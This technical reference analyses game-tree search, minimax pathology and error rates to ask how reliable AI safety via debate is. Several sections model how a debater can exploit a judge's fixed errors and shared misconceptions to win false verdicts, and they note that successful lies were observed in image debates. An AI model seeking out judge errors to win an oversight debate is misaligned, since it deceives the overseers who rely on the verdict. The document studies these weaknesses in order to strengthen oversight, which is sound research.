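Awari has far fewer positions than Qubic and a slightly smaller tree, but it was solved 23 years later, and its solution was about 300 million times as large. In Qubic and go-moku, a player who threatens to complete a line leaves the opponent little choice but to block it. A long series of threats can therefore win the game, which lets solvers ignore most of the tree. Awari has no such shortcut, so its solvers had to work through the positions by computer. Heule and Rothkrantz conclude that whether anyone can solve a game depends more on which shortcuts apply to it than on the size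 of its tree.

### Hard positions and ordinary ones

A complexity class describes the hardest positions in a family. To prove that a game is PSPACE-complete, mathematicians typically construct artificial positions that force the players to simulate the evaluation of a logical formula like the one in the Formula Game. Such a proof shows that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve every position unless P equals PSPACE, but it does not show that the starting position or positions from ordinary games are hard.

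In Hex, the starting position is easy to judge. John Nash showed in 1949 that the first player can force a win on an empty board of any size. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have a winning strategy.

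This argument doesn't reveal the strategy. Demaine and Hearn list finding an efficient description of it as an open problem, even though the same player wins for every n. The PSPACE-completeness theorem concerns boards that already have stones on them. For checkers on an n by n board, the outcome from a natural starting position is open, and the EXPTIME-completeness result again concerns arbitrary positions.

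Hard positions can also look simple. In Go, a ladder is a series of threats to capture a group of stones, in which the defender has few sensible replies. Crâşmaru and Tromp proved in 2000 that deciding whether a ladder ends in a capture is PSPACE-complete. So even a narrow part of the game can be as hard as any problem in PSPACE.

### How much of the tree a program must search

Even without transpositions, a program does not need to examine all b^d leaves. Suppose Alice can force a win in a uniform tree where she and Bob have d/2 turns each. To prove this, a program needs one winning move at each of Alice's turns but must check every move at each of Bob's. Only Bob's turns multiply the number of leaves, so the proof needs b^(d/2) of them. In the eight-leaf tree at the start of this reference, Alice opened with S and Bob had one turn, so a program could prove her win with two leaves, one below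 U and one below V.

When the leaves hold scores instead of wins and losses, the program has to prove that Alice can get at least a certain score and that Bob can stop her from getting more. The two proofs share one leaf, so together they use 2b^(d/2) − 1 leaves.

Alpha-beta search, the standard method in chess programs, can reach this minimum. Suppose it has found a move for Alice worth 4 and starts on another. If Bob has a reply to the second move that holds her to 2, the program can drop that move without looking at his other replies. The method saves most when it tries the best move first at every position. In chess it would then examine about 35^40 leaves, or 10^62, instead of 10^123. If it tries moves in the worst order, it examines every leaf.

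A program can't know the best move order in advance, because the search is meant to find the best moves, so it has to guess, often from a quick search of the next few moves. Good guesses and stored positions can greatly reduce the number of positions it examines. Allis wrote in 1994 that the chances of anyone solving Othello in the near future were "extremely remote". In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a modified alpha-beta program to prove that the game is a draw, and examined far fewer positions than earlier research had predicted.

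Plaat found proofs significantly smaller than alpha-beta's best case in chess, checkers and Othello by allowing for transpositions and for differences in the number of options at each position. Because of these differences, one winning move may need a much shorter proof than another.

These savings let a program search up to twice as deep for the same effort, but they don't change the game's complexity class. If b stays at 35, b^(d/2) is about 5.9^d, which still grows exponentially with the length of the game. The savings also don't shorten the debate, which follows one line of d moves.

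### Games that can last exponentially long

Most of the difference between the PSPACE and EXPTIME games in the first table comes from how long they can last. An n by n game of Othello ends within n² − 4 moves, because each move fills a square and four are full at the start. A program can therefore search the game one line of play at a time with polynomial memory. In generalised chess and checkers, a single line can be exponentially long, so polynomial memory may not be enough to store it.

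The program can instead list every position and work backwards from the finished games, a method called retrograde analysis. Each playable square in checkers is empty or holds one of four kinds of piece, so an n by n board has at most 5^(n²/2) positions. The program can label them all in exponential time, which puts the game in EXPTIME, but storing the list takes exponential memory.

A polynomial limit on the number of moves brings these games back into PSPACE. Suppose generalised checkers ends in a draw after some polynomial number of moves without a capture. The number of pieces limits the number of captures, so the whole game has polynomial length, and the generalised version is PSPACE-complete instead of EXPTIME-complete. Chess has a similar rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. The EXPTIME result leaves this rule out. With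 a polynomial version of the rule, generalised chess would also be in PSPACE, because captures are limited in the same way and pawns can only move forward.

In Go, the complexity class depends on the rules about repeated positions, even though an ordinary game has about the same number of moves and options under each set of rules. Lichtenstein and Sipser proved that Go is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, using positions in which no repetition can arise. Robson then used repeated captures, known as kos, to prove that Go is EXPTIME-complete under Japanese rules. Some countries forbid players to recreate any earlier position, and for that version theorists know only that the difficulty lies between PSPACE and EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. Irving and colleagues specify "turn limited Go" when they list games that debate could decide in principle.

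Halving lets debaters check a computation of 2^s steps in s rounds, but it does not remove the need for a limit. It works when the sequence of steps is fixed, because Alice can then name the state at the halfway point. A player who claims a forced win in chess has to beat every possible defence, and the position halfway through depends on which defence the opponent chooses.

A turn limit makes the problem easier by changing the question from whether White can force a win to whether White can force a win within T moves. If White needs T + 1, the answer is no, even though White can win the unlimited game. Some polynomial limit might be long enough for most positions that people care about. But unless PSPACE equals EXPTIME, no polynomial limit is long enough for every position in generalised chess, because that problem is EXPTIME-complete and debates of polynomial length can decide only problems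 in PSPACE.

### Pleading that a game is too long

Irving and colleagues propose that a debater who claims a game will outlast the turn limit must avoid losing before that limit. This contest is itself a game of limited length, so debate between perfect players can decide whether the claim is justified. The judge only has to check whether the game ended in time.

Debaters could also plead ignorance for reasons other than length. In the holiday debate, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. To defeat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that the judge considers neither offset by nor hard to compare with any advantage of Alaska.

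Irving and colleagues use two small trees to show when a claim about length should succeed. The leaves hold numbers, and Alice wants a high result while Bob wants a low one. Bob claims the tree's value is at most 4, and the debate allows only two moves. The trees below follow their description.

```
Tree 1

Alice moves                root = 4
                          /        \
Bob moves             L = 4        R = 2
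                      /   \        /   \
Alice moves          4     7      2    D = 5

/   \
                                      5     3

Tree 2

Alice moves                root = 5
                          /        \
Bob moves             L = 4        R = 5
                      /   \        /   \
Alice moves          4     7     10    D = 5

/   \
                                      5     3
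```

In the first tree, Alice has no good argument that two moves are too few. If she goes to L, Bob moves to the 4, and if she goes to R, he moves to the 2. Either way, he proves his claim within the limit. The tree also has three-move lines, but they do not affect the result. Irving and colleagues regard the extremely long games possible in Go as lines of this kind.

The second tree differs in one leaf, where a 10 replaces the 2. Alice now goes to R. Bob can end the game there only by moving to the 10, which would refute his own claim, so he moves to D. The debate has now reached its limit, and Alice has shown that two moves can't settle the question. With a third move, she would take the 5 and prove Bob wrong.

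Her successful plea does not show that Bob is wrong. If the 5 below D were a 1, D would be worth 3, the whole tree would be worth 4, and Bob's claim would be true. But Alice could still go to R, Bob would still move to D, and the judge would see the same two moves.

If the judge had to name a winner on Bob's original claim, choosing Alice would reject a true claim when the leaf is a 1, and choosing Bob would accept a false one when it is a 5. The judge can avoid both errors by declaring the question unresolved, but that verdict doesn't indicate which side is more likely to be right or how many more moves the debaters would need to find out.

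## How judge error spreads through depth and branching

When a debate stops too early to settle the question, the judge may still have to name a winner, and will sometimes name the wrong one. Perfect players do not correct such mistakes, because each is trying to win the judge's verdict. Two optimal debaters therefore reach the minimax value of the judge's marks, whether or not those marks are correct. In the eight-leaf tree, one wrong mark below U was enough to make Bob win.

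If the judge wrongly counts a leaf as a win, a debater has as much reason to aim for it as for a true win. The effect of a longer or wider debate therefore depends on where the judge's mistakes are and whether the debaters can find them.

### Scores and estimates

A novice can score a finished game of Go by applying the rules. But if play stops at move 100 of a game that would have lasted 250, the novice has to estimate who would have won, which takes skill the novice lacks.

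Debates on ordinary questions can end near either extreme. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof of several thousand pages, in which Alice claims to have found the first mistake. The debaters narrow the dispute to one logical step about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who doesn't know these terms may still see that the step follows from statements both sides accept, much as a novice can count a Go score. But Irving and colleagues expect the example to make readers uneasy, and they ask whether people are good at checking logic that contains words they don't understand.

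When the judge has to estimate, an optimal debate of d moves has the same result as a chess program that searches d moves ahead and uses the judge's estimates as its scores. Research on whether deeper search improves a program's decisions is therefore also evidence about longer debates.

### Errors that debaters cannot foresee

A fresh judge error is a random mistake that the judge makes after the debate has ended, such as a lapse of attention. Suppose that the chance of one is at most e for every transcript, and that Alice's side of the question is true. The proof that she loses little takes two lines:

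1. Alice has a strategy that leads only to leaves she has truly won, whatever Bob does.
2. Wherever the debate ends, the judge recognises her win with probability at least 1 − e.

Fresh errors therefore lower the winning chance of the side with the true answer by at most e. This limit holds for any number of moves and any number of options per move, because the judge rules only once, on one transcript.

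The limit e has to hold for every leaf, not just on average. If a judge errs on 1 per cent of transcripts overall but on 30 per cent of highly technical ones, Bob will try to make the debate technical. Alice may then lose up to 30 per cent of the time, even though neither player can predict any single mistake.

Repeating a debate reduces fresh errors. If the judge errs 10 per cent of the time and the debaters hold the same debate three times, the majority verdict is wrong only if at least two of the three rulings are wrong, which happens 2.8 per cent of the time.

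### Errors that debaters can look for

A fixed judge error is one the judge always makes on a particular leaf. A person with a firm misconception makes such errors, as does a trained model that always gives the same output for the same transcript. Debaters who face such a judge often enough can learn which transcripts produce the wrong verdict. Irving and colleagues observed successful lies of this kind in their image debates.

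Suppose Bob has one statement left and all b of his possible replies should lose to Alice. The judge misjudges each reply independently with a probability of 1 per cent. The chance that at least one reply is misjudged is 1 − 0.99^b, which is 26 per cent for 30 replies and 95 per cent for 300. With 300 replies, a judge who is right about 99 per cent of transcripts would therefore give Bob the win 95 per cent of the time, because Bob chooses the transcript.

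Natural language allows far more replies. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^60 strings of 20 words. Most of them are nonsense, and a judge is likely to treat near-identical sentences alike, so the assumption of independent errors is much too pessimistic here. But if even a tiny share of errors were independent, Bob would almost certainly have a winning reply.

Alice may be able to avoid this by choosing a different move earlier. Finding out whether errors near the leaves affect the debate's result requires tracing them back up the tree.

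### How fixed errors move up the tree

An extra move can make the result more or less reliable, depending on the position. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work through the cases in which a player has two moves. If the error rate is 1 per cent at the positions these moves lead to, the error one move earlier is as follows:

| True value of the two moves | What has to go wrong | Error one move earlier |
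|---|---|---|
| Both win | The judge misjudges both | 0.01% |
| One wins, one loses | The judge misjudges only the winning move | 0.99% |
| Both lose | The judge misjudges at least one | 1.99% |

Error increases only when both moves lose, because a single mistake about either one gives the player a false win. Zuckerman and colleagues infer that any game either side could win has some positions where deeper search does harm.

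The overall effect depends on how common each case is. It can be calculated for an idealised tree in which every position has b moves, the true values of neighbouring positions are unrelated, and the judge's errors are small and independent. Call a position lost if the player to move loses with best play, and won otherwise. A position is lost only if all b moves give the opponent a won position. If the share of lost positions, p, is the same at every level, then

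```
p = (1 − p)^b
```

*An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) uses this equation to construct fair games. If the leaves have a noticeably higher or lower share of wins, one side is almost certain to have a forced win in a deep tree.

Now let x be the chance that the judge's marks make a lost position look won, and y the chance that they make a won position look lost. One move earlier, these chances are approximately

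```
new x  =  b × y
new y  =  b × p² / (1 − p)²  × x
```

The first line holds because a lost position looks won if any one of its b moves looks winning. In the second line, spare winning moves protect a won position, so when errors are rare, they overturn it only if it has exactly one winning move. The share of won positions with exactly one winning move is b × p × (1 − p)^(b−1) / (1 − p), which simplifies to b × p² / (1 − p)² because (1 − p)^b equals p. This share is about 76 per cent for b = 2 and 23 per cent for b = 30.

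Over two moves, one by each player, both kinds of error grow by a factor of b² × p² / (1 − p)². A wider tree protects won positions more, but it also gives players in lost positions more chances to find a mistake, and the second effect is larger.

| Options per move (b) | Share of lost positions (p) | Growth of a small error over two moves | Error on lost positions four moves before leaves with a 0.1% error rate |
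|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.382 | 1.5 times | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.165 | 3.9 times | 1.4% |
| 30 | 0.081 | 6.9 times | 3.7% |

The last column uses exact probabilities instead of the approximation, which overstates the growth once errors become common. With two options per move and a 1 per cent error rate at the leaves, the error rate on lost positions reaches about 7 per cent after ten moves. In a deep enough tree, nearly every position on the same level gets the same score, whatever its true value.

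These figures are calculated from the assumptions above, and no one has measured such growth in a debate. They also assume that the judge is no more accurate after a long debate than after a short one. If two more moves reduced the error at the leaves by more than the growth factor, the longer debate would be more reliable.

### Minimax pathology

Computer scientists found the same effect when they tried to prove that deeper search helps game-playing programs. Beal published an analysis in 1980, and Nau had independently reached a similar result in his 1979 thesis. Luštrek's *Pathology in heuristic search* describes Beal's model, in which every position is a win or a loss and the program mistakes one for the other at a rate that does not depend on search depth. Working the scores back up the tree amplified the errors, so deeper search led to worse play. Chess programs were meanwhile getting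 stronger by searching deeper, and researchers called this conflict minimax pathology.

Nau's 1982 paper demonstrated the effect in a playable game, since critics could object that no real game looked like these models. Judea Pearl had invented the game to study search methods. The board is a grid of random ones and zeros. One player cuts it in half vertically and discards a half, the other does the same horizontally, and they continue until one square remains. If that square holds a 1, the player who moved last wins. Nau's program evaluated a position by counting its ones, which is sensible because more ones make a win for the last mover more likely.

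Nau calculated how often the program would choose correctly between a winning and a losing move. With 15 moves left, it was right 58.8 per cent of the time if it looked one move ahead, but only 50.1 per cent, about chance, if it looked 13 ahead. The deeper search did worse even though counting ones becomes much more accurate near the end of the game. With three moves left, a one-move search was right 94.7 per cent of the time.

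The program was less accurate when it searched two to 13 moves ahead than when it looked only one move ahead. Its accuracy then rose from 50.1 per cent at 13 moves to 100 per cent at 14, where the search was deep enough to guarantee the right choice. A debate could behave similarly if added moves bring no overall gain until the dispute reaches something the judge can settle by rule.

Nau (1983) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing* that deeper search eventually makes decisions random in any uniform tree with a large enough branching factor, if the evaluation meets two conditions. It must have at least some minimum chance of giving its highest score to any position, and the scores of neighbouring positions must have only a limited effect on that chance. As the search deepens, it becomes almost certain that every available move will receive the highest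 score, so the program has to pick one at random.

His simulations of Pearl's game were consistent with the theorem, although the game does not satisfy all the theorem's conditions. With six moves left and two options per move, searching four moves ahead instead of one raised accuracy from 80.9 to 83.3 per cent. With six options per move, the deeper search lowered accuracy from 61.9 to 56.5 per cent.

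According to Nau, Pearl found in 1983 that preventing this in a certain class of games requires the evaluation's error to fall by more than half with each additional move of search. For two options, the small-error calculation above requires a smaller fall, about a fifth per move on average. For ten options it requires about a half, and for 30 about three-fifths.

### Why chess programs gain from depth

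In Pearl's game, the two halves of the board have independent values. Chess positions usually change a little at a time, so a strong position tends to lead to other strong positions. Nau tested whether this difference matters by changing how the board is filled. In his incremental games, every move in the tree has a random value of +1 or −1, and a final square holds a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it add up to more than zero. The rules and the method of evaluation stay the same, but neighbouring positions now tend to have similar values because they share most of the moves leading to them.

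| Game | Options per move | Moves left | Correct when searching one move | Correct with a deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearl's game | 2 | 15 | 58.8% | 50.1% at 13 moves |
| Pearl's game | 6 | 6 | 61.9% | 56.5% at 4 moves |
| Incremental game | 2 | 14 | 87.7% | 98.1% at 12 moves |
| Incremental game | 6 | 6 | 98.5% | 99.9% at 4 moves |

The figures for incremental games come from 3,200 simulated games for each combination of size and branching factor. Deeper search helped at every size Nau tried, and a higher branching factor did not reverse the benefit. He concluded that similarity between neighbouring positions is one reason chess and checkers are not pathological.

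Luštrek's explanation does not depend on this similarity. His model resembles Beal's but gives positions real-number values and adds random noise to each estimate. A single move can change the value by only a limited amount. Positions close to an even starting point are therefore nearly even, and a small misestimate can make a slight advantage look like a loss. Many positions further down are clearly won or lost, so the same amount of noise rarely changes who seems to be ahead. The error in terms of wins and losses therefore shrinks with depth, and in this model it does so fast enough to outweigh the amplification.

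The benefit disappears if the evaluation has too few possible scores. Minimax removes extreme scores as it works up the tree, so a coarse scale can soon shrink to two values. This happens faster with a larger branching factor b, because each step keeps only one of b scores.

Pearl proposed early wins as another explanation. Chess has checkmates and other abrupt endings at many depths, and a program that reaches one can score it exactly. When he added endings at random levels to his model, the pathology disappeared. In *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, Abramson (1985) obtained a similar result without changing the game. He programmed the evaluation to recognise patterns, such as a complete row of ones, that guarantee a win well before the last move. This removed the pathology in every case he tested where simple counting had produced it. Pattern recognition also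 helped in a smaller game without pathology, where looking ten levels into a 12-level tree won 90 games out of 100, compared with 66 for simple counting.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) combined these explanations in one set of simulations and experiments. In its account, pathology is most likely when positions have many options, neighbouring positions differ greatly in value, and the evaluation uses few distinct scores. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in the 2010 experiments, deeper search was harmful in 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of the chess endgame positions tested, although it helped overall. Kalah, a game of moving seeds between pits, was pathological throughout once its branching factor was high enough.

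Deeper search can make a program's scores less accurate while improving its choice of moves. Zuckerman and colleagues describe a study that found this in chess endgames with a king and rook against a king. The errors were similar for all the positions compared, so the best move still tended to score highest. Likewise, a debate judge whose bias affects two holiday destinations equally could still rank them correctly. But if one debater argues yes and the other no, a bias towards "yes" favours one side and could decide the verdict.

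Finer scores do not always prevent pathology. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) built artificial games in which every winning position has one move guaranteed to keep the win. Each other move loses the win with a probability they could set, called the critical rate. Standard minimax search was pathological when the critical rate was 0.7 or higher, even with finely graded scores modelled on those of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

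They mainly studied Monte Carlo tree search, which builds its tree one position at a time and rates each move by the average score of the positions found below it. They simulated 500 games of depth 50 for each setting and ran the search for between 10 and 100,000 steps. At a critical rate of 1, longer searches led to worse decisions in every setting they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many options and the search spread its effort widely, and at 0.5 it almost never happened.

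They also proved that for a critical rate of 1, a search that spreads its effort widely enough can become pathological even if it scores every position perfectly. Far down the tree, the proportion of won positions is nearly the same below a good move as below a bad one, so the averages no longer distinguish them. Similarly, in the eight-leaf tree, Alice wins two of the four leaves below each opening. A debater trained with this kind of search could therefore play badly even with an exact judge.

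### What kind of evaluator a debate judge is

A judge who only names a winner uses the coarsest possible scale. Irving and colleagues mention a finer one, on which the judge gives Alice any score from −1 to 1 and Bob the opposite. They propose it to discourage a losing debater from gambling on risky arguments, but it would also distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. The judge's task would be harder, and the scores would have to reflect how close the debate actually was.

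Debates also have very high branching factors, because a debater can say almost anything. But a debater can win early. If Alice misquotes a document and Bob shows the judge the passage, the judge may reject her claim at once. The more often this happens, the more debate resembles chess rather than Pearl's game.

It is harder to say whether neighbouring positions are similar. Two transcripts that differ only in the last statement share most of their content, so a judge will often see them similarly. But debaters train to find the one statement that changes the judge's mind, as the passport did in the debate about Bali. Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after each statement. They say the method is not working if every statement still reverses that opinion near the end. Such reversals would also suggest that the judge sees neighbouring positions very differently,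 which is one of the conditions for pathology.

The judge's errors are unlikely to be independent. A judge who accepts a false premise will probably misjudge many of the transcripts that rely on it. In an extreme case, the judge gets every transcript wrong on 1 per cent of questions and none wrong on the rest. The side with the true answer then loses only 1 per cent of questions, however many options there are. If the judge instead had an independent 1 per cent chance of misjudging each of 300 final replies, that side would lose about 95 per cent of the time. Clustered errors are therefore much less harmful on average, but on the affected questions the honest debater loses even with perfect play.

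Greater depth can make the judge more or less accurate. Extra moves help if they narrow a broad disagreement to a claim the judge can check, but they do harm if they make the transcript too long to follow. Irving and colleagues warn that people who can take in only a few statements at a time may be weaker judges.

A game-playing program can reduce this error by changing how it combines scores, but a debate cannot. Nau tested a rule that treats scores as probabilities of winning and multiplies them together, instead of taking the highest or lowest as minimax does. In Pearl's game with ten moves left, a search eight moves deep chose correctly 74.7 per cent of the time with this rule and 58.1 per cent with minimax. In a debate, each player picks the statement with the best result for that player, so the players' own choices produce the maximum and minimum. The judge can change how it scores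 a transcript but cannot stop the debaters from seeking the scores that favour them.

### Voting by several judges

Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges to reduce the effect of people's prior beliefs. The vote helps less if the judges make the same mistakes.

If three judges each misjudge a fixed 1 per cent of transcripts, independently of one another, their majority verdict is wrong for about 0.03 per cent of transcripts, because at least two of them have to misjudge the same one. If Bob has 300 final replies, the chance that none of them wins him a false verdict rises from 5 per cent with one judge to 91 per cent with three. But if half of each judge's errors are common to all judges, a panel of any size will misjudge at least 0.5 per cent of transcripts. The chance that none of Bob's replies wins him a false verdict is then at most 22 per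 cent.

Choosing the judges at random after the debate adds some protection. Bob may know exactly which mistakes each person makes, but he doesn't know who will decide. One person's fixed error then acts like a fresh error, because Bob can't foresee whether that person will be drawn. He can still look for the transcript that misleads the largest share of possible judges. The table shows how often that transcript wins him a false verdict if the judges come from a large pool.

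| Share of the pool that misjudges the transcript | One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 30% | 22% | 8% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 75% |

Adding judges to a panel makes a correct verdict more likely if most people in the pool would judge the transcript correctly, and less likely if most would judge it wrongly. Voting therefore cannot correct a false belief that most of the pool shares, and a skilled debater has an incentive to look for one.

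Irving and colleagues also propose giving more weight to better judges. They suggest finding them by comparing each judge with a majority vote, or by testing people independently of the debates. The comparison fails when most judges make the same error, because a judge who avoids it will look like a poor one. Independent testing does not have this weakness. Irving and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Stanovich and West, in which measures of cognitive ability and open-mindedness partly predicted how much people's beliefs distorted their judgement of arguments.

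## How players' mistakes weaken the evidence of a single game

Even a judge who never errs can reach the wrong verdict, because a player in a winning position may make a mistake and lose. Irving and colleagues say that one line of play between strong enough debaters is "evidence of the result from the entire tree". The strength of that evidence depends on how often the players make mistakes and how many chances they have to make them.

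### Slips in a long game

The slip rate, s, is the chance that a player with a won position gives it away on one turn. Suppose a game has no draws and lasts exactly d moves, and the judge always scores the final position correctly. Suppose also that on every turn the player to move has a lapse with probability s. A lapse in a won position gives the opponent a won position, while a lapse in a lost position changes nothing because every move there leaves the opponent winning. So the opponent has a won position right after any lapse, whatever happened earlier.

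This makes it easy to work out who wins:

1. If neither player lapses, the side with the true win keeps it to the end. The chance of this is (1 − s)^d.
2. If there are any lapses, the player who had the last one loses. Between equally good players, that is the side with the true win about half the time.

The chance that the winner matches the true value of the game is therefore

```
(1 − s)^d + ½ × [1 − (1 − s)^d]  =  [1 + (1 − s)^d] / 2
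```

| Slip rate | 10 moves | 80 moves, about a game of chess | 150 moves, about a game of Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 96% | 93% |
| 1% | 95% | 72% | 61% |
| 5% | 80% | 51% | 50% |

A fresh judge error does the same harm at any depth, but players' slips add up over the d moves of a game. For the right side to win 95 per cent of games, nine games in ten must be free of slips. That allows a slip rate of 0.13 per cent per move over 80 moves but only 0.07 per cent over 150, so the allowed rate halves when the length of the game doubles.

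The formula is exact when averaged over games in which the side with the win moves first and games in which it moves second. It is off by at most s/2 for either order alone. The assumption that s stays the same throughout matters more. A player who is far ahead can often make a careless move and still win, which makes real results more reliable than the formula suggests, but an opponent who seeks out difficult positions makes them less reliable.

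Repeating the game helps if the mistakes are independent. If the chance of a mistake is 1 per cent per move and a game lasts 80 moves, the majority result of 11 games is right about 95 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for one game. But two copies of the same program are likely to repeat their mistakes.

### Skill and truth

When the players differ in skill, a long game mostly shows who is better. If Alice has slip rate s_A and Bob has s_B, Bob makes the last slip with probability about s_B/(s_A + s_B). In a long enough game, this is Alice's chance of winning, whether her original position was won or lost.

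Suppose Alice lapses on 1 per cent of her turns and Bob on 4 per cent of his. Only 13 per cent of their 80-move games are then free of lapses. Alice wins 83 per cent of games in which perfect play would give her the win, and 70 per cent of those in which it would give Bob the win. If a judge starts out thinking each side is equally likely to be right, a win for Alice should raise the probability of her side being right to only 54 per cent. A win for Bob, the weaker player, is stronger evidence and should raise the probability for his side to 64 per cent.

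Irving and colleagues remark that the winner of a professional Go game is probably the better player. Longer games make that inference safer, but they also make it harder to tell which opening claim was right, which is what debate needs the game to show.

Irving and colleagues want debaters of about equal strength, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute. They propose self-play, in which both debaters use the same network. This removes the difference in skill, but under the formula for equal players, the outcome still approaches a coin toss as the game gets longer. They also suggest holding two debates with the order of play reversed, to cancel any advantage of moving first. If the debaters also swapped sides of the question, two wins for the same side would be evidence about the question, whereas a player who won both debates would probably have won through skill.

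### The share of moves that keep the win

How branching affects the slip rate depends on what share of the available moves keep the win. A player who chooses at random among 30 moves slips one time in 30 if 29 of them keep the win, and 29 times in 30 if only one does.

Chess endgames show how this works for players who do not choose at random. Tablebases list the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces left. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) used them to check moves in positions with up to six pieces. The study covered 24.6 million moves from amateur games on an internet server and 880,000 from tournaments between the world's strongest players, leaving out positions that were already lost. It defined a blunder as any move that worsened the position's minimax value, such as one that turned a win into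 a draw.

The share of legal moves that are blunders, β, predicts errors well. Anderson and colleagues modelled a player who is c times as likely to choose any particular safe move as any particular blunder. The chance of a blunder is then

```
β / [c − (c − 1)β]
```

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. With these values, the formula gives the following slip rates:

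| Moves available | Moves that keep the win | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 30 | 15 | 6% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 6% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 38% | 8% |
| 30 | 1 | 66% | 22% |

A position with 30 legal moves is no harder than one with two if half the moves are safe in each. Extra moves make mistakes more likely only if they make safe moves rarer. In the amateur games, when only one move was safe, players blundered more often as the number of alternatives grew. The difficulty of the position could also matter more than the player's skill. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions where 90 per cent of moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did in positions where 30 per cent were.

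Debaters can often shorten a debate by allowing more options at each turn, which affects how often they make mistakes. Suppose Bob must find the one faulty step among 1,024. He can choose the faulty half ten times in a row, or name the step at once. If c is 100 in both cases, he succeeds 91 per cent of the time by halving and 9 per cent of the time by naming the step. Naming the step gives him only one chance to make a mistake, but that choice is much harder. Nobody has shown that a value of c fitted to chess endgames applies to a choice among a thousand options, and a debater who can check every step quickly would be far better at naming the faulty one.

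### Programs checked against solved games

Measuring a slip rate requires knowing the true value of each position, so most of the evidence comes from small or solved games. Even in these games, strong programs can fall well short of perfect play. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square of a rectangular board and removing it along with every square below and to the right. Whoever takes the top-left corner loses. The researchers compared the moves in 60 self-play games for each setting with an exact solver's moves. They also tested a version that learned from some of the solver's answers during training.

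| Game | Standard program: best moves | Standard program: perfect games | With solver's help: best moves | With solver's help: perfect games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 0 of 60 | 84.9% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9 by 10 | 60.9% | 0 of 60 | 94.8% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10 by 11 | 47.4% | 0 of 60 | 100% | 60 of 60 |

The Connect Four solver ranks quick wins above slow ones, so some of the program's misses in that game still left it in a winning position. In Chomp, a miss from a winning position leads to a losing one. The standard program's slip rates were therefore about 39 and 53 per cent, and it made its first mistake on the opening move of every game. At a slip rate of 39 per cent, the formula for equal players gives a result barely above chance for a ten-move game.

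In sample games on 9 by 9 and 10 by 10 boards, the standard program matched the solver on every winning turn. It failed on a 90-square board, which is smaller than the 10 by 10, so board size was not the main difficulty. Square boards have a simple winning strategy, which is to take the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner and then mirror the opponent's moves. A program trained with the solver's help played the 10 by 11 board without error, which also suggests that the standard program lacked the right training signal.

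Self-play also has trouble finding the simple solution to Nim. *Impartial Games* (2022), by Zhou and Riis, reports that AlphaZero-style programs find Nim harder to learn as the board grows. Under the binary rule, changing a single digit can reverse who wins, so learning only part of the pattern gives a program no information about who wins.

Programs also miss wins because a wide tree forces them to search selectively. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle in which Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero, missed a forced checkmate after examining 60 million positions, 92.5 per cent of which followed a single first move. Stockfish, which searches more broadly, found the checkmate after examining about 500 million. One puzzle can't give a slip rate, but it shows that a strong program can miss a win that search can find.

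Matches between programs are much weaker evidence of perfect play than games against a solver. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026) had programs play against perfect solvers for Connect Four and 7 by 7 Hex. Because a perfect opponent punishes every mistake that matters, they counted how often each program's result fell short of the opening position's true value. In Hex, a program that looked only one move ahead fell short less often than every version of AlphaZero they trained. It also beat the strongest version head to head, averaging 0.38 on a scale from −1 to 1. In Connect Four, it was nearly level with the strongest version, scoring −0.09.

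For Othello and 9 by 9 Go, Boige and colleagues had no practical solver, so they used another program as the opponent. They caution that those matches "cannot reveal how far either agent is from optimal play". Two programs that score evenly against each other may both play nearly perfectly, or may make mistakes equally often.

The same researchers also tested programs on the artificial games they had introduced in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think* (2025). These games have known values, and an experimenter can set their depth, branching factor and difficulty separately. The one-move program estimated values more accurately than AlphaZero in deep, narrow trees and in shallow, wide ones. Its advantage in choosing moves was smaller in the deep, narrow trees, where AlphaZero's search could make up for poor estimates. Because their trees are uniform, the artificial games lack some features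 of real ones.

### The cost of near-perfect Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how the compute needed to play Hex well grows with the size of the board. He trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9 and rated them on the Elo scale, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. He set the rating of perfect play using MoHex, a program that can play perfectly on boards of these sizes.

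The compute needed for perfect play increased sevenfold each time the board's side grew by one cell. On the 9 by 9 board, a single graphics card took just under three hours to train a model to within 50 Elo points of perfect play, enough to win about 43 per cent of games against a perfect player. The best models played about as well as MoHex.

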